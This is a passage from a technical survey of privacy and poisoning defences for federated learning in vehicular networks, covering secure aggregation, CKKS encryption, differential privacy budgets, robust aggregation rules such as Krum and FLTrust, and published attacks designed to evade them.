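| 128 | 94.7% | 47.5% | 1.7% |
| 256 | 17.5% | 11.5% | 0.2% |

A dishonest server can do better by choosing the first layer's biases so that more examples end up alone. In that setting, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered more than 90 percent of batches of several hundred on many data sets. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also assumes a dishonest server. It recovers exact rows of numerical data and adds a test for identifying which rows are correct, since they can't be judged by eye as a photograph can. Nodes have some defence, as *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes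 a light statistical check of the received model before training starts and reports that it catches the known kinds of tampering.

Other work supports this case but is not conclusive. *SPEAR++* (2025) reports exact recovery from batches ten times larger than its predecessor could handle. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) reports good reconstructions from one type of image transformer at batch sizes of one to four, with smaller gains at 16 and 32.

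The danger to a vehicle or phone therefore depends at least as much on the model as on the batch size. Full images from a large object detector look fairly safe. Small models trained on tables of numbers look much less safe, including the classifier of safety messages, which has 22 inputs and fully connected layers. Each of the 128 units in its first layer can reveal at most one example, so the subtraction attack could recover at most 128 messages from an update. The attack would also need a gradient from a single step, whereas vehicles in that study trained for more than one step before sharing their weights.

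Partial leaks can matter too. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to learn only whether a particular record was in the training data, which for a car could mean whether it made a certain trip. Valadi and colleagues caution that failed reconstructions don't rule out such leaks.

### Secure aggregation

The aggregator needs only the sum of the updates to compute their average, so it doesn't need to see any single one. In secure aggregation, each pair of nodes agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One node adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the aggregator adds up the updates.

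Suppose vehicles A, B and C want to average their biases. A and B share the mask 5, A and C share −2, and B and C share 4. In each pair, the vehicle that comes first in the alphabet adds the mask.

| Vehicle | Its bias | Masks | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.8 | +5 − 2 | 2.2 |
| B | −1.0 | −5 + 4 | −2.0 |
| C | −1.2 | +2 − 4 | −3.2 |
| Sum | −3.0 | 0 | −3.0 |

The aggregator divides −3.0 by three and gets the correct average of −1, but the numbers it received look nothing like the biases. Real protocols use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, and draw masks evenly from the full range, so every masked value is equally likely whatever the bias was. To avoid sending each other millions of masks, each pair of nodes exchanges public keys, derives the same short secret from them, and feeds it to a random number generator that produces a mask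 for every parameter.

Now suppose C drives out of range after the three have agreed on their masks but before it sends anything. The aggregator adds 2.2 and −2.0 and gets 0.2, although the biases of A and B sum to −1.8. The difference of 2 comes from the masks they shared with C, which no longer cancel.

Keith Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published the best-known solution in 2017. Before sending its update, each node splits its masking secret into shares and gives one to every other node, encrypted so that the aggregator can't read them in transit. The secret can be rebuilt from any large enough group of shares. When C disappears, the other nodes send the aggregator their shares of C's secret, and it rebuilds C's masks and subtracts the leftover 2.

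But if C was only slow, and its −3.2 arrives after the aggregator has rebuilt C's masks, the aggregator can remove them and read the bias of −1.2. To prevent this, each node adds a second mask of its own and splits that into shares as well. The other nodes reveal the shares of a node's pairwise masks if it dropped out, or of its own mask if it stayed, but never both, so a late message stays unreadable.

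A vehicular network would need this repair often, because the protocol takes at least four exchanges with the aggregator and a car may be in range for less than a minute. The designers also have to choose how many shares the repair requires. If ten cars take part and seven must remain, the round can finish after three departures but not after four. A lower threshold allows more departures, but it also lets a smaller group of dishonest cars help the aggregator unmask another car's update.

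Secure aggregation guarantees that the aggregator learns nothing about individual updates beyond their sum, as long as not too many nodes collude with it. The sum can still reveal a lot. If only two cars take part, either one can subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's. *Images in Motion?* (2025) cites work showing that an attacker who sees sums over several rounds, and knows who took part in each, may be able to separate the individual updates. With the numbers above, a round with all three cars gives −3.0, and a later round without C gives −1.8 if the model has barely changed. The difference is C's bias. Roadside units can generally tell which cars are nearby, so they would know which ones took part in each round.

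Summing updates from many nodes makes reconstruction harder. If ten cars each compute one gradient from 32 examples, their sum is equivalent to the gradient of a batch of 320, and Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's passive attack recovered only 12 percent of photographs at a batch size of 300. But they add that secure aggregation alone doesn't stop membership inference, which is why designers usually combine it with differential privacy.

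### Homomorphic encryption with CKKS

Homomorphic encryption achieves a similar result without pairwise masks. The nodes encrypt their updates, the aggregator adds the encrypted updates, and whoever holds the secret key decrypts the total. In *Secure Distributed Learning for CAVs*, Najjar, Huang and colleagues (2025) recommend CKKS, a scheme named after its inventors, Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song, for connected vehicles. CKKS works on decimal numbers, which suits model weights, and gains speed by allowing tiny rounding errors.

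CKKS packs a long list of weights into the coefficients of one polynomial and encrypts the polynomial as a single ciphertext. In a common setting, each ciphertext holds up to 4,096 numbers, so the message classifier's 7,138 parameters fit into two ciphertexts, while the driver-monitoring model's 2.2 million parameters need about 540. Adding two ciphertexts adds all 4,096 pairs of numbers at once.

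The addition works because decryption is linear. In simplified form, a ciphertext is a pair $(c_0, c_1)$ that satisfies

$$c_0 + c_1 s = \Delta m + e \pmod q,$$

where $s$ is the secret key, $m$ the packed numbers, $\Delta$ a large scaling factor that preserves the decimals, $e$ a small random error, and $q$ the limit at which values wrap around. Without $s$, the pair looks random. Adding two ciphertexts part by part gives

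$$(c_0 + c_0') + (c_1 + c_1')\,s = \Delta(m + m') + (e + e') \pmod q .$$

The holder of $s$ computes the left side, divides by $\Delta$, and gets $m + m'$ with negligible error. If the three vehicles above pack their weight and bias as (2.0, −0.8), (2.1, −1.0) and (1.9, −1.2), the total decrypts to approximately (6.0, −3.0). The aggregator computes this total without being able to read any of the numbers.

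The errors grow with every operation, and much faster with multiplication than with addition. Schemes for long computations have to refresh their ciphertexts periodically, which is very slow. Federated averaging needs only additions and at most one multiplication by a known factor, so Najjar and colleagues use a "leveled" version of CKKS, which supports a fixed number of multiplications without refreshing.

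Choosing who holds $s$ is the harder design question. If the aggregator has it, the encryption protects updates from eavesdroppers but not from the aggregator. Correia, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning*, use a different homomorphic scheme but face the same choice. In their design, a trusted third party creates the keys, gives every node the same secret key, and gives the aggregator only what it needs to compute on ciphertexts. The nodes then decrypt the new global model.

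A shared key is convenient but poorly suited to a fleet of cars, because anyone who extracts it from one on-board unit can read any update they intercept from another car. Correia and colleagues rule this out by assuming that all nodes are honest and that none colludes with the server. They also describe multi-key versions of CKKS, in which each node has its own secret key and the nodes encrypt under a joint public key. Decrypting the total then requires partial decryptions from the nodes, so one stolen key is not enough. The nodes must therefore stay reachable until the end of the round, although one of these versions tolerates dropouts.

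If the aggregator doesn't have the decryption key, CKKS hides each update from it and, unlike noise, does so with almost no loss of model accuracy. But every node that decrypts the new global model can subtract the old one to get the average update, which carries the same risk in small groups as under secure aggregation.

### Clipping, noise and the privacy budget

Masks and encryption control who sees an update. Differential privacy limits what anyone can infer from the numbers they do see, including the final model. A node first clips its update $u$, meaning the change it wants to make to the model, so that its length is at most $C$. It then adds random noise to every parameter:

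$$\tilde u = u \cdot \min\!\Big(1, \frac{C}{\lVert u \rVert}\Big) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I).$$

The noise on each parameter has standard deviation $\sigma C$. Clipping also shrinks large honest updates, so a car with unusual data loses some of its influence.

In the ten-vehicle detector, the attacker changed the bias from −1 to −11. With $C = 1$, clipping cuts this change from 10 to 1, so the attacker's bias becomes −2 and the average moves by only 0.1, to −1.1. The person behind the van scores 1.6 − 1.1 = 0.5, and the detector still finds them. This works only if the node clips the attacker's update, and somebody who controls the node can skip that step.

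The noise itself causes errors. With $\sigma = 1$, each of the ten biases gets noise of standard deviation 1, so their average has noise of standard deviation $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$. The detector misses the person if the average bias falls below −1.6, which happens in about 3 percent of draws without any attacker. Adding the same noise to the weight raises this to about 7 percent.

The protection this buys has an exact definition. Let $u$ and $u'$ be any two clipped updates that a node might have sent. The system is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible observations,

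$$\Pr[\text{observation in } S \mid u] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[\text{observation in } S \mid u'] + \delta .$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that the observer sees nearly the same thing either way. The $\delta$ allows for rare exceptions, and here it is one in 100,000. Two clipped updates can differ by up to $2C$. A standard accounting method gives Gaussian noise a privacy loss per round of

$$\rho = \frac{(2C)^2}{2(\sigma C)^2} = \frac{2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)} .$$

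(Systems that hide only whether a node took part use $C$ instead of $2C$, which makes $\rho$ four times smaller.) For $\sigma = 1$, $\rho$ is 2 and $\varepsilon$ is 11.6. An observer could become about 100,000 times more confident in one possible update than another, which is very little privacy. Doubling the noise lowers $\varepsilon$ to 5.3 and that factor to about 200, but the detector then misses the person in 17 percent of draws.

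Combining noise with secure aggregation gives a much better trade-off between privacy and accuracy. The aggregator sees only the sum, so each of the ten nodes can add a small part of the noise, as long as the total is large enough.

| Noise on each node's bias | What the aggregator sees | Noise on the average | $\varepsilon$ for one round | Chance of missing the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every update | 0.32 | 11.6 | 3% |
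| 2 | Every update | 0.63 | 5.3 | 17% |
| 0.32 | Only the sum | 0.10 | 11.6 | One in a billion |
| 0.63 | Only the sum | 0.20 | 5.3 | 0.1% |

The protection in the last two rows depends on nodes adding noise and keeping it secret from the aggregator. Nodes that omit their noise or reveal it weaken the protection of the other nodes.

The privacy loss also accumulates, because the observer learns something new from each round. The values of $\rho$ add up to $2T/\sigma^2$ over $T$ rounds. One hundred rounds at $\sigma = 1$ give $\rho = 200$ and an $\varepsilon$ of almost 300. Keeping the total at the level of one round requires ten times as much noise. With ten vehicles, even the version that shares the noise would then miss the person in 27 percent of draws. With a thousand vehicles, the noise on the average would be only 0.01 and would hardly matter. Differential privacy therefore suits a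 city-wide server better than a single roadside unit, because it works best for large groups.

Real models also have far more parameters than this detector. Clipping limits the length of the whole update, but noise is added to each parameter separately, so the length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters. For the message classifier with $\sigma = 1$, the noise would be about 84 times as long as the longest update that clipping allows, and averaging over many nodes would have to cancel nearly all of it.

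Some designers add less noise, enough to disrupt known attacks but not enough for a useful formal guarantee. Zhu and colleagues tested this against their own attack. Noise with a variance of 0.001 lowered the accuracy of an image classifier from 76.3 to 73.3 percent but did not stop the leak. A variance of 0.01 stopped it but lowered accuracy to 45.3 percent. Setting the smallest gradients to zero worked better, blocking the attack once they removed more than a fifth of the values. Du and colleagues also found that simple compression defeats current reconstruction attacks with little loss of accuracy. Such measures are attractive for phones because they also reduce traffic, but they offer no guarantee against future attacks, and the attack in *SPEAR++* reportedly already withstands some noise.

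### Replacing an update that nobody can read

Gül and colleagues warn that attackers can manipulate exchanged gradients as well as eavesdrop on them, and Li and colleagues describe a "middleman" who replaces messages in transit. None of the tools above authenticates messages, so such an attacker can still replace a car's ciphertext with another encrypted with the same public key.

With homomorphic encryption, the attacker doesn't have to discard the original update. Suppose an honest car sends an encrypted bias of −1. The attacker encrypts −10, adds it to the intercepted ciphertext, and forwards the result, which decrypts to −11. The attacker has not read the car's update, and the aggregator sees an ordinary ciphertext. This works because anyone can add to an encrypted update, not just the aggregator. Masks have the same weakness, because adding −10 to a masked bias on its way to the aggregator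 lowers the sum by 10. All the privacy guarantees still hold during such an attack. Correia and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that outsiders can neither disrupt messages nor inject poisoned data, but an open radio channel doesn't justify that assumption.

The remedy is for the node to sign the finished ciphertext or masked update, together with the round number so that nobody can replay an old one. Strong node-side protection needs signatures as well as masks or encryption, plus shared noise if the group is large enough. It would keep a curious aggregator from reading individual updates and prevent an outsider from changing them. A participant with valid credentials could still encrypt and sign a bias of −11, and the aggregator would add it to the sum, unable to see it.

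## The case for checking updates where they are combined

A bias of −11 can arrive with a valid signature, so catching it requires judging whether honest training could have produced that value. The operator can't leave this check to the node, because the attacker may control the node. The aggregator is the first machine that holds several nodes' updates at once, so it is the first that can compare them.

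Checking updates where they are combined also spares phones extra calculations that would drain their batteries. A roadside unit or cloud server runs on mains power, and its operator can add processors. The operator can also install a better check on one server without waiting for every carmaker and phone owner to update their software. The same check catches harmful updates that no attacker caused. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) lists crashes, faulty hardware and unreliable channels among the reasons a machine may send wrong numbers, and a car with a misaligned camera could damage the model in the same way.

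Plain averaging must be replaced with robust aggregation, which combines updates by a rule that limits the influence of outliers. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no fixed weighted sum of updates withstands even one attacker. Their proof uses a general form of the model replacement formula.

### The median, the trimmed mean and Krum

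Yin and colleagues analysed two rules that treat every parameter separately. Let $u_{i,j}$ be the value that node $i$ sends for parameter $j$, with $N$ nodes in the round. The coordinate-wise median is

$$g_j = \operatorname{median}(u_{1,j}, \dots, u_{N,j}) .$$

The trimmed mean drops the largest and the smallest fraction $\beta$ of the values and averages the set $U_j$ that remains:

$$g_j = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)N} \sum_{u \in U_j} u .$$

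In the ten-vehicle detector, nine vehicles send a bias of −1 and the attacker sends −11. The median of ten values is the average of the two middle ones, which are both −1, so the bias stays at −1 and the person behind the van still scores 0.6. Sending −1,000 would make no difference. The trimmed mean with $\beta = 0.1$ drops the −11 and one of the −1s, so it also gives −1.

Honest vehicles rarely agree so exactly. If the nine honest biases run from −0.6 to −1.4 in steps of 0.1, both rules give −1.05 instead of the honest average of −1. The attacker occupies a place at the low end of the list and so shifts the middle by half a step. Yin and colleagues show that no rule can remove this influence entirely. If a share $\alpha$ of the nodes is malicious and each node has $n$ examples, then even for well-behaved problems the error can't fall below the order of

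$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}} .$$

Adding vehicles shrinks the second term but not the first, which falls only if each vehicle has more data or the attackers' share drops.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, picks one node's whole update. The aggregator decides how many attackers, $f$, it wants to withstand, and gives each update the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2 ,$$

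where $\mathcal{N}_i$ contains the $N - f - 2$ updates closest to $u_i$. It then uses the update with the lowest score. In the detector with $f = 1$, each vehicle has seven such neighbours. An honest vehicle scores 0 and the attacker scores 7 × 10² = 700.

Counting only the nearest neighbours matters because two attackers can defeat a rule that adds up the distances to all other vehicles. Suppose eight honest vehicles send −1, one attacker sends −101, and its partner sends −12.1, which is the average of all ten values. The partner's squared distances to the other vehicles add up to about 8,900, compared with 10,100 for each honest vehicle, so that rule would choose −12.1. Krum with $f = 2$ counts only the six nearest neighbours, which gives each honest vehicle a score of 0 and the partner about 740, so it chooses −1.

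Krum uses only one node's update, which wastes the training done by every other node. Multi-Krum instead averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. Engineers often prefer it, although it had no proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) supplied one in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. Their bounds for Multi-Krum are never worse than Krum's.

The computing requirements in the table come from *A survey on secure decentralized optimization and learning* (2024), and the limits for the median and trimmed mean come from *Sensitivity Curve Maximization* (2024). Here $d$ is the number of parameters.

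| Rule | Attackers it tolerates | Out of ten vehicles | Computing cost grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Fewer than half | 4 | $dN$ |
| Trimmed mean | A share of up to $\beta$ | 1 if $\beta = 0.1$, 4 if $\beta = 0.4$ | $dN \log N$ |
| Krum | Fewer than $(N-2)/2$ | 3 | $N^2(d + \log N)$ |

The rules fail abruptly beyond these limits. If five attackers send −11, the median is −6. If two attackers send −11 and $\beta = 0.1$, one −11 remains after trimming, the bias becomes −2.25, and the detector misses the person.

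The checks are a modest amount of computation for a server. For the driver-monitoring model with 2.2 million parameters, Krum needs 45 distances between the updates from ten cars, or about 100 million squared differences, which an ordinary processor should finish in well under a second. A hundred cars need 4,950 distances and about 11 billion squared differences, which would probably take seconds.

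Two practical requirements are harder to meet. One party has to see all the updates in a round, and the trimmed mean and Krum also need the number of attackers as an input (*PoCQ*, 2026). No party can see all the updates under secure aggregation, or in a network without a server, where each car sees only its neighbours' models. In small groups, the rules also have few updates to compare. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) notes that with four participants, the median and a trimmed mean with $\beta = 0.25$ are the same calculation. Krum can still run with four participants and $f = 1$, but its guarantee requires five.

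### Honest cars that look like attackers

All three rules rely on honest updates resembling one another. Suppose nine cars drive in daylight and send a bias of −1, while the tenth drives mostly at night, when people produce a weaker signal, and sends 0. Averaging gives −0.9, so a person in the dark with $x = 0.47$ scores 0.94 − 0.9 = 0.04 and is detected. Taking the median gives −1, which lowers the score to −0.06. All ten cars then miss this person because the median discards the only update trained on such images.

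The proofs have the same weakness. Both Yin and colleagues and Blanchard and colleagues assume that all honest nodes draw their data from the same source. Krum's original guarantee also requires honest gradients to lie close to the true one. With one attacker among ten vehicles, the formula limits their typical distance from the true gradient to about a fifth of that gradient's length. With three attackers, the limit is about a ninth. The true gradient shrinks as training nears its end, so a nearly finished model may fall outside the guarantee even if the honest vehicles' gradients are fairly similar.

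*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves a bound for a slightly modified Krum that allows honest nodes to differ. If $H$ is the set of honest nodes and $\bar u$ their average update, the chosen update $u^*$ satisfies

$$\lVert u^* - \bar u \rVert^2 \le 6\Big(1 + \frac{f}{N-2f}\Big) \cdot \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{i \in H} \lVert u_i - \bar u \rVert^2 .$$

With ten vehicles and one attacker, the factor is 6.75, so the result can differ from the honest average by 2.6 times the typical spread of honest updates. An attacker can move the result further when the cars drive on more varied roads. In the experiments in *SpectralKrum* (2025), Krum applied to whole updates had a mean accuracy of only 26 to 28 percent across attacks, worse than simple medians.

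Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) add in *EnCAgg* that carefully made malicious updates can cluster together and be mistaken for the honest group, and that attackers may behave well in some rounds to build trust. In their defence, the server starts with at least two nodes it knows to be honest. It reduces every update to the two dimensions in which the updates differ most, groups nearby points, and uses the known honest nodes to identify the honest group. A small generator model then creates artificial points around the edge of that group, which connect it to honest updates just outside but not to distant updates. The server averages only the real updates. Zhang, Yang and colleagues report better results than earlier defences on digits, small photographs and news recommendation.

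A carmaker could use its own test cars as the known honest nodes. The car that drives at night would then be more likely to have its update accepted, especially if one of the test cars also drove at night.

### Following each vehicle over time

An aggregator can also compare a vehicle with its own past, which avoids penalising it for unusual roads. Badu-Marfo, Al Mallah and Farooq (2024), in *Defense via Behavior Attestation against Attacks in Connected and Automated Vehicles*, propose Vehicular AttestedFL, which tests whether a node is really training. It uses three checks:

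1. The distance between the node's model and the global model should shrink over the rounds.
2. The node's successive updates should point in similar directions.
3. The error of the node's model on a small test set held by the aggregator should fall.

The algorithm accepts a node only if it passes all three checks, but the experiments tested each check separately. The task was to predict traffic speeds on 223 road links in downtown Toronto. Five simulated roadside units trained the model, and one or two of them attacked by sending random weights, either in every round or alternating with honest updates.

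| Attack | Distance check | Direction check | Test-error check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights in every round | Good | Strong | Weak |
| One attacker alternates | Strong | Weak | Good |
| Randomly chosen attackers alternate | Strong | Weak | Good |

These ratings are based on curves of the global model's error, and Badu-Marfo and colleagues give no detection rates. They also do not settle where to set the threshold for the distance check, which performed best overall. The results support the idea that an alternating attacker leaves a trace in its history, but random weights are the easiest poison to recognise. A car that flips labels still trains, but on false labels, so it would probably pass the first two checks.

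HaghighiFard and Coleri (2024), in *Secure Hierarchical Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks Using Dynamic Client Selection*, use a vehicle's history to decide whether it may take part at all. They temporarily block a vehicle whose updates change direction sharply between rounds. Their later scheme, in *Secure Cluster-Based Hierarchical Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025), has two levels. Nearby vehicles form a cluster, one of them (the cluster head) combines the members' updates, and the mobile operator's core network combines the clusters. In each round the cluster head does the following:

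1. It ranks the members by a reliability score and selects the top 75 percent. The score adds a vehicle's past accuracy to the share of rounds in which it contributed, and subtracts the share in which the system flagged it.
2. It computes how many standard deviations the length of each update lies from the mean length (the Z-score), and blocks a vehicle for five rounds if the result reaches 3.
3. It measures the angle between each update and the cluster's average. If this has changed abruptly since the last round, it falls back on the vehicle's previous parameters.
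4. It averages the accepted updates, giving reliable vehicles more weight.

The core network repeats these checks on the cluster heads and blocks any cluster whose update points in a different direction from the others.

HaghighiFard and Coleri simulated 25 or 50 moving vehicles that learned to recognise handwritten digits, with different digits on different vehicles. A fifth of the vehicles attacked from the first round by adding strong random noise, reversing their gradients, or both. Accuracy was about 95 percent without an attack, and under attack the full scheme stayed within 2 to 3 percent of that. Accuracy fell by up to 17 percent with the Z-score check alone and by up to 12 percent with the direction check alone. With 25 vehicles at short range and both attacks combined, training settled after 65 rounds, compared with 62 without an attack.

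The Z-score check is weak in small clusters because no value in a group of ten can lie more than three standard deviations from the group's mean. In the detector, one change of 10 against nine changes of zero gives a Z-score of exactly 3, and any variation among the honest vehicles lowers it. If a cluster head uses only its own members' statistics, the check can almost never block a member of a cluster of ten or fewer, so detection depends on the other checks. The attacks were also crude, since the noise shifted every parameter by 2 on average, and HaghighiFard and Coleri did not test label flipping or backdoors.

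The resource argument also applies only partly to this design, because the cluster head is itself a car and has to store every member's last model and test the new ones on validation data. Both this scheme and Vehicular AttestedFL need clean test data and a record of each vehicle that persists through certificate changes and short contacts.

### Comparing updates with trusted data

With enough clean data, the aggregator doesn't need an honest majority. In a method called FLTrust, the server trains on a small clean dataset of its own and uses the resulting update, $u_0$, as a reference. It gives each node's update the weight

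$$t_i = \max\big(0, \cos(u_i, u_0)\big) ,$$

where the cosine is 1 for updates in the same direction and negative for those more than 90 degrees apart. It also rescales every update to the length of $u_0$. Suppose the server's own training raises the detector's weight and bias by 0.1 each. The attacker wants to leave the weight alone and lower the bias by 10. The cosine is −0.71, so the attacker's update gets no weight at all, and nine more like it would get none either.

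The source of the clean data is less obvious. *FL-OA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) assigns the checking to a third-party auditor that already has suitable data. The server forwards the updates to the auditor, which trains a reference update and returns a trust score and a rescaled update for each node. Before comparing updates, the auditor selects the 30 percent of each update's parameters that are largest or deviate most from the other nodes' values, because differences are harder to see across millions of parameters. The nodes also add an extra gradient calculation and a correction term to their training to keep honest updates closer together.

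*FL-OA* tested its method on small photographs in ten classes, using 100 simulated devices, 20 of which trained in each round. When half the devices sent random noise and the data were very unevenly distributed, the method was 63 percent accurate, compared with 38 percent for Multi-Krum and 34 percent for FLTrust. A rival method, FLgym, did equally well. When 70 percent of the devices reversed half of their parameters, *FL-OA*'s method reached 61 percent, while averaging the updates reached 16 percent.

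These results are impressive for a malicious majority, but some of the advantage comes from the modified training, so Zhang, Yu and colleagues caution against comparing final accuracies directly. The modification also requires two gradients per training step, which roughly doubles the computing on each node and so moves work back to cars and phones. The auditor's dataset came from the same collection as the devices' data and was equally uneven, which a real auditor would struggle to match. The auditor also reads every update, so a driver who distrusts the aggregator has little reason to prefer this system.

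### Attacks designed to pass the checks

The vehicular defences above faced attackers who made little effort to hide. In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Garg, Jönsson and colleagues (2024) built two attacks to evade such defences. Their model predicts a car's path, as 17 points, from a camera image. They trained it on about 72,000 images from European roads, divided among 40 simulated vehicles, four of them malicious. The server picked ten vehicles at random in each of 30 rounds.

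In the first attack, FLStealth, the attacker trains one model honestly and a second to make large errors while staying numerically close to the first. The table gives the average error of the predicted paths on test images, and lower is better.

| Defence | Error without attack | Error under FLStealth |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging only | 3.11 | 342 billion |
| Trimmed mean | 3.16 | 3.3 million |
| FLTrust | 3.04 | 484 |
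| Removing vehicles that worsen the combined model | 3.06 | 42 |
| Krum | 3.56 | 5.42 |
| Multi-Krum | 3.46 | 4.69 |
| Testing each vehicle's model on clean images | 3.03 | 3.03 |

Krum and Multi-Krum limited the damage but made the model worse even without an attack. Testing each model on the server's clean images worked best, because FLStealth's updates look close to honest ones but their errors still show up in the test. The fourth defence in the table removes vehicles one at a time according to their effect on the combined model. When two attackers' updates partly cancelled out, removing either one made the model worse, so this defence sometimes removed honest vehicles instead. Garg and colleagues therefore proposed LossFusion, which runs both error-based defences and keeps whichever result does better on the clean images. It held the error at 3.09 and also stopped an older attack that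 had got past the test of individual models.

Random selection of vehicles explains part of the trouble. A tenth of the fleet was malicious, but the trimmed mean removed only two vehicles at each end, and about 4 percent of rounds would include three or four attackers. Over 30 rounds, the chance of at least one such round is about 72 percent. A rule therefore has to tolerate the largest number of attackers likely in any round, rather than the average number, which is difficult when a roadside unit receives updates from ten cars at a time.

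The second attack, the Off-Track Attack, is a backdoor that makes the predicted path turn when a coloured square appears in the image. When Garg and colleagues added the square, the error rose by 0.33 without a defence, 0.39 with FLTrust and 0.20 with LossFusion. With Multi-Krum it rose by only 0.06, but the predicted paths still showed the car turning. These increases look small partly because the error is averaged over all 17 points and the attack changes only the last five. Garg and colleagues conclude that none of the defences worked. Clean test images don't reveal the backdoor because they don't contain the square, and the attackers' updates resemble honest ones because most of their training data is honest. A single successful round also puts the backdoor into every car's model.

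Newer defences look for smaller traces. *FL-OA* examines the most unusual parameters rather than the whole update, and *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* uses the 28 features mentioned earlier. Neither has a published test against the Off-Track Attack. *FL-OA* was tested against the backdoor technique Neurotoxin, but the tests measured only overall accuracy, so they don't show whether a backdoor would have survived.

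Many attacks on robust rules require the malicious nodes to coordinate, which is difficult among devices that come and go. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) removed this requirement. Each compromised node shifts its honest update in a preset direction, using recent changes in the global model to estimate how large the shift can be. It doesn't communicate with other attackers or have information about which defence the server uses. The table shows the effect when 20 percent of the nodes attacked.

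| Rule | Digits: accuracy without attack | Points lost | Small photographs: accuracy without attack | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 95.0 | 81.4 | 86.5 | 76.5 |
| Median | 94.6 | 12.2 | 82.4 | 26.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.7 | 15.2 | 80.4 | 51.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 94.6 | 12.5 | 81.6 | 21.9 |
| FLTrust | 95.5 | 7.4 | 80.2 | 8.8 |

The older rules lost a good deal of accuracy on digits but still prevented a collapse. Three more elaborate defences, SignGuard, FLAME and FreqFed, each lost about 80 points on the same task, nearly as much as averaging. Several defences broke even when attackers made up only 5 percent of participants. XFED only lowers overall accuracy, so these results don't show how the rules would handle an uncoordinated attack on one class, such as pedestrians.

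Mouri and colleagues recommend FLTrust if the server can obtain clean data, and otherwise Multi-Krum as long as fewer than 20 percent of the nodes are malicious, which means at most one attacker for a roadside unit with ten cars. They also object that a server with its own training data departs from the principle of federated learning. This is less of a problem for driving data, since a carmaker can record images with its own test cars or use a public driving dataset, as Garg and colleagues did, without using its customers' data. Making that dataset representative is harder. When Mouri and colleagues skewed the mix of classes in the reference data for a shopping dataset, the accuracy of FLTrust fell from 73.9 to 61.9 percent. A reference set recorded mostly in daylight could likewise lead the server to give too little weight to updates from cars that drive at night.

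## The case for fitting protection to each node

A roadside unit can check every update it receives, but a phone has to encrypt or add noise to its own update before sending it. If the operator sets one level of protection for all nodes, that level has to suit the weakest. Full encryption may make phones miss the deadline, or drain their batteries until their owners opt out. A level that every phone can manage leaves cars with less protection than they could easily handle.

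Losing the phones would also hurt the remaining nodes. If one of ten nodes is malicious and four honest phones drop out, the attacker's share of the average rises from a tenth to a sixth. A sum of six updates also hides each one less well than a sum of ten.

Nodes also differ in how much protection they need. A car that trains a large object detector and a small classifier of safety messages has good reason to protect the classifier more heavily, because the classifier's updates reveal more. According to *FinP* (2025), a node with unusual data is easier to identify because its model fits that data more closely than other nodes' models do. A car that drives mostly at night would be one example. Giving every node the same noise can meet the privacy requirement but severely slows learning when nodes' data differ, according to *LAPA-based Dynamic Privacy Optimization for Wireless Federated Learning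 in Heterogeneous Environments* (2025).

*Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026) therefore recommends protection that varies with the device, the application and the current risk, for example by strengthening encryption when the system detects an anomaly.

### The choice as an optimisation

Let $p_i$ be the protection that node $i$ uses, such as the share of its update that it encrypts. The operator wants to solve

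$$\min_{p_1,\dots,p_N}\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,L_i(p_i) \;+\; h\,P(p_1,\dots,p_N)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad t_i(p_i)\le T_i,\quad d_i(p_i)\le D_i,\quad e_i(p_i)\le E_i \quad\text{for every node } i.$$

Here $L_i$ is the chance that an attacker learns something private from node $i$, and $s_i$ is the harm this would do. $P$ is the chance that poisoning succeeds, and $h$ is the harm from a poisoned model. The protection must stay within the node's limits on time ($T_i$), traffic ($D_i$) and energy ($E_i$). Time may be the tightest limit for a moving car, and energy for a phone.

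Suppose encrypting a whole update uses 20 units of energy and leaves an expected privacy loss of 0.05, while encrypting a tenth of it uses 3 units and leaves a loss of 0.3. A car has 100 units available and a phone has 5. If both must follow the same rule, they can encrypt only a tenth, and the total loss is 0.6. Letting the car encrypt its whole update lowers the total to 0.35 without increasing the phone's energy use.

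A poorly encrypted update mainly exposes its own sender, but a poisoned one damages the model that every node downloads, so $P$ depends on everyone's choices. A self-interested phone owner has some reason to use battery power to protect privacy, but little reason to use it to prevent poisoning.

Published systems solve parts of this problem. In *P3SL* (2025), Fan, Yoon and colleagues let each device minimise $\alpha \cdot \text{leakage} + (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{energy}$, where $\alpha$ expresses how much the device's owner values privacy. A limit on peak power prevents overheating. The server adjusts the noise until the shared model is accurate enough, without learning what resources each device has. *Energy Efficient Federated Learning with Hyperdimensional Computing over Wireless Communication Networks* (2026) instead fixes the privacy level at $\varepsilon = 25$, which gives very little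 privacy, and minimises energy by adjusting bandwidth, transmit power and processor speed.

Neither system addresses poisoning, but *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) does. It adjusts the amount of noise during training to balance privacy, resistance to poisoning and accuracy.

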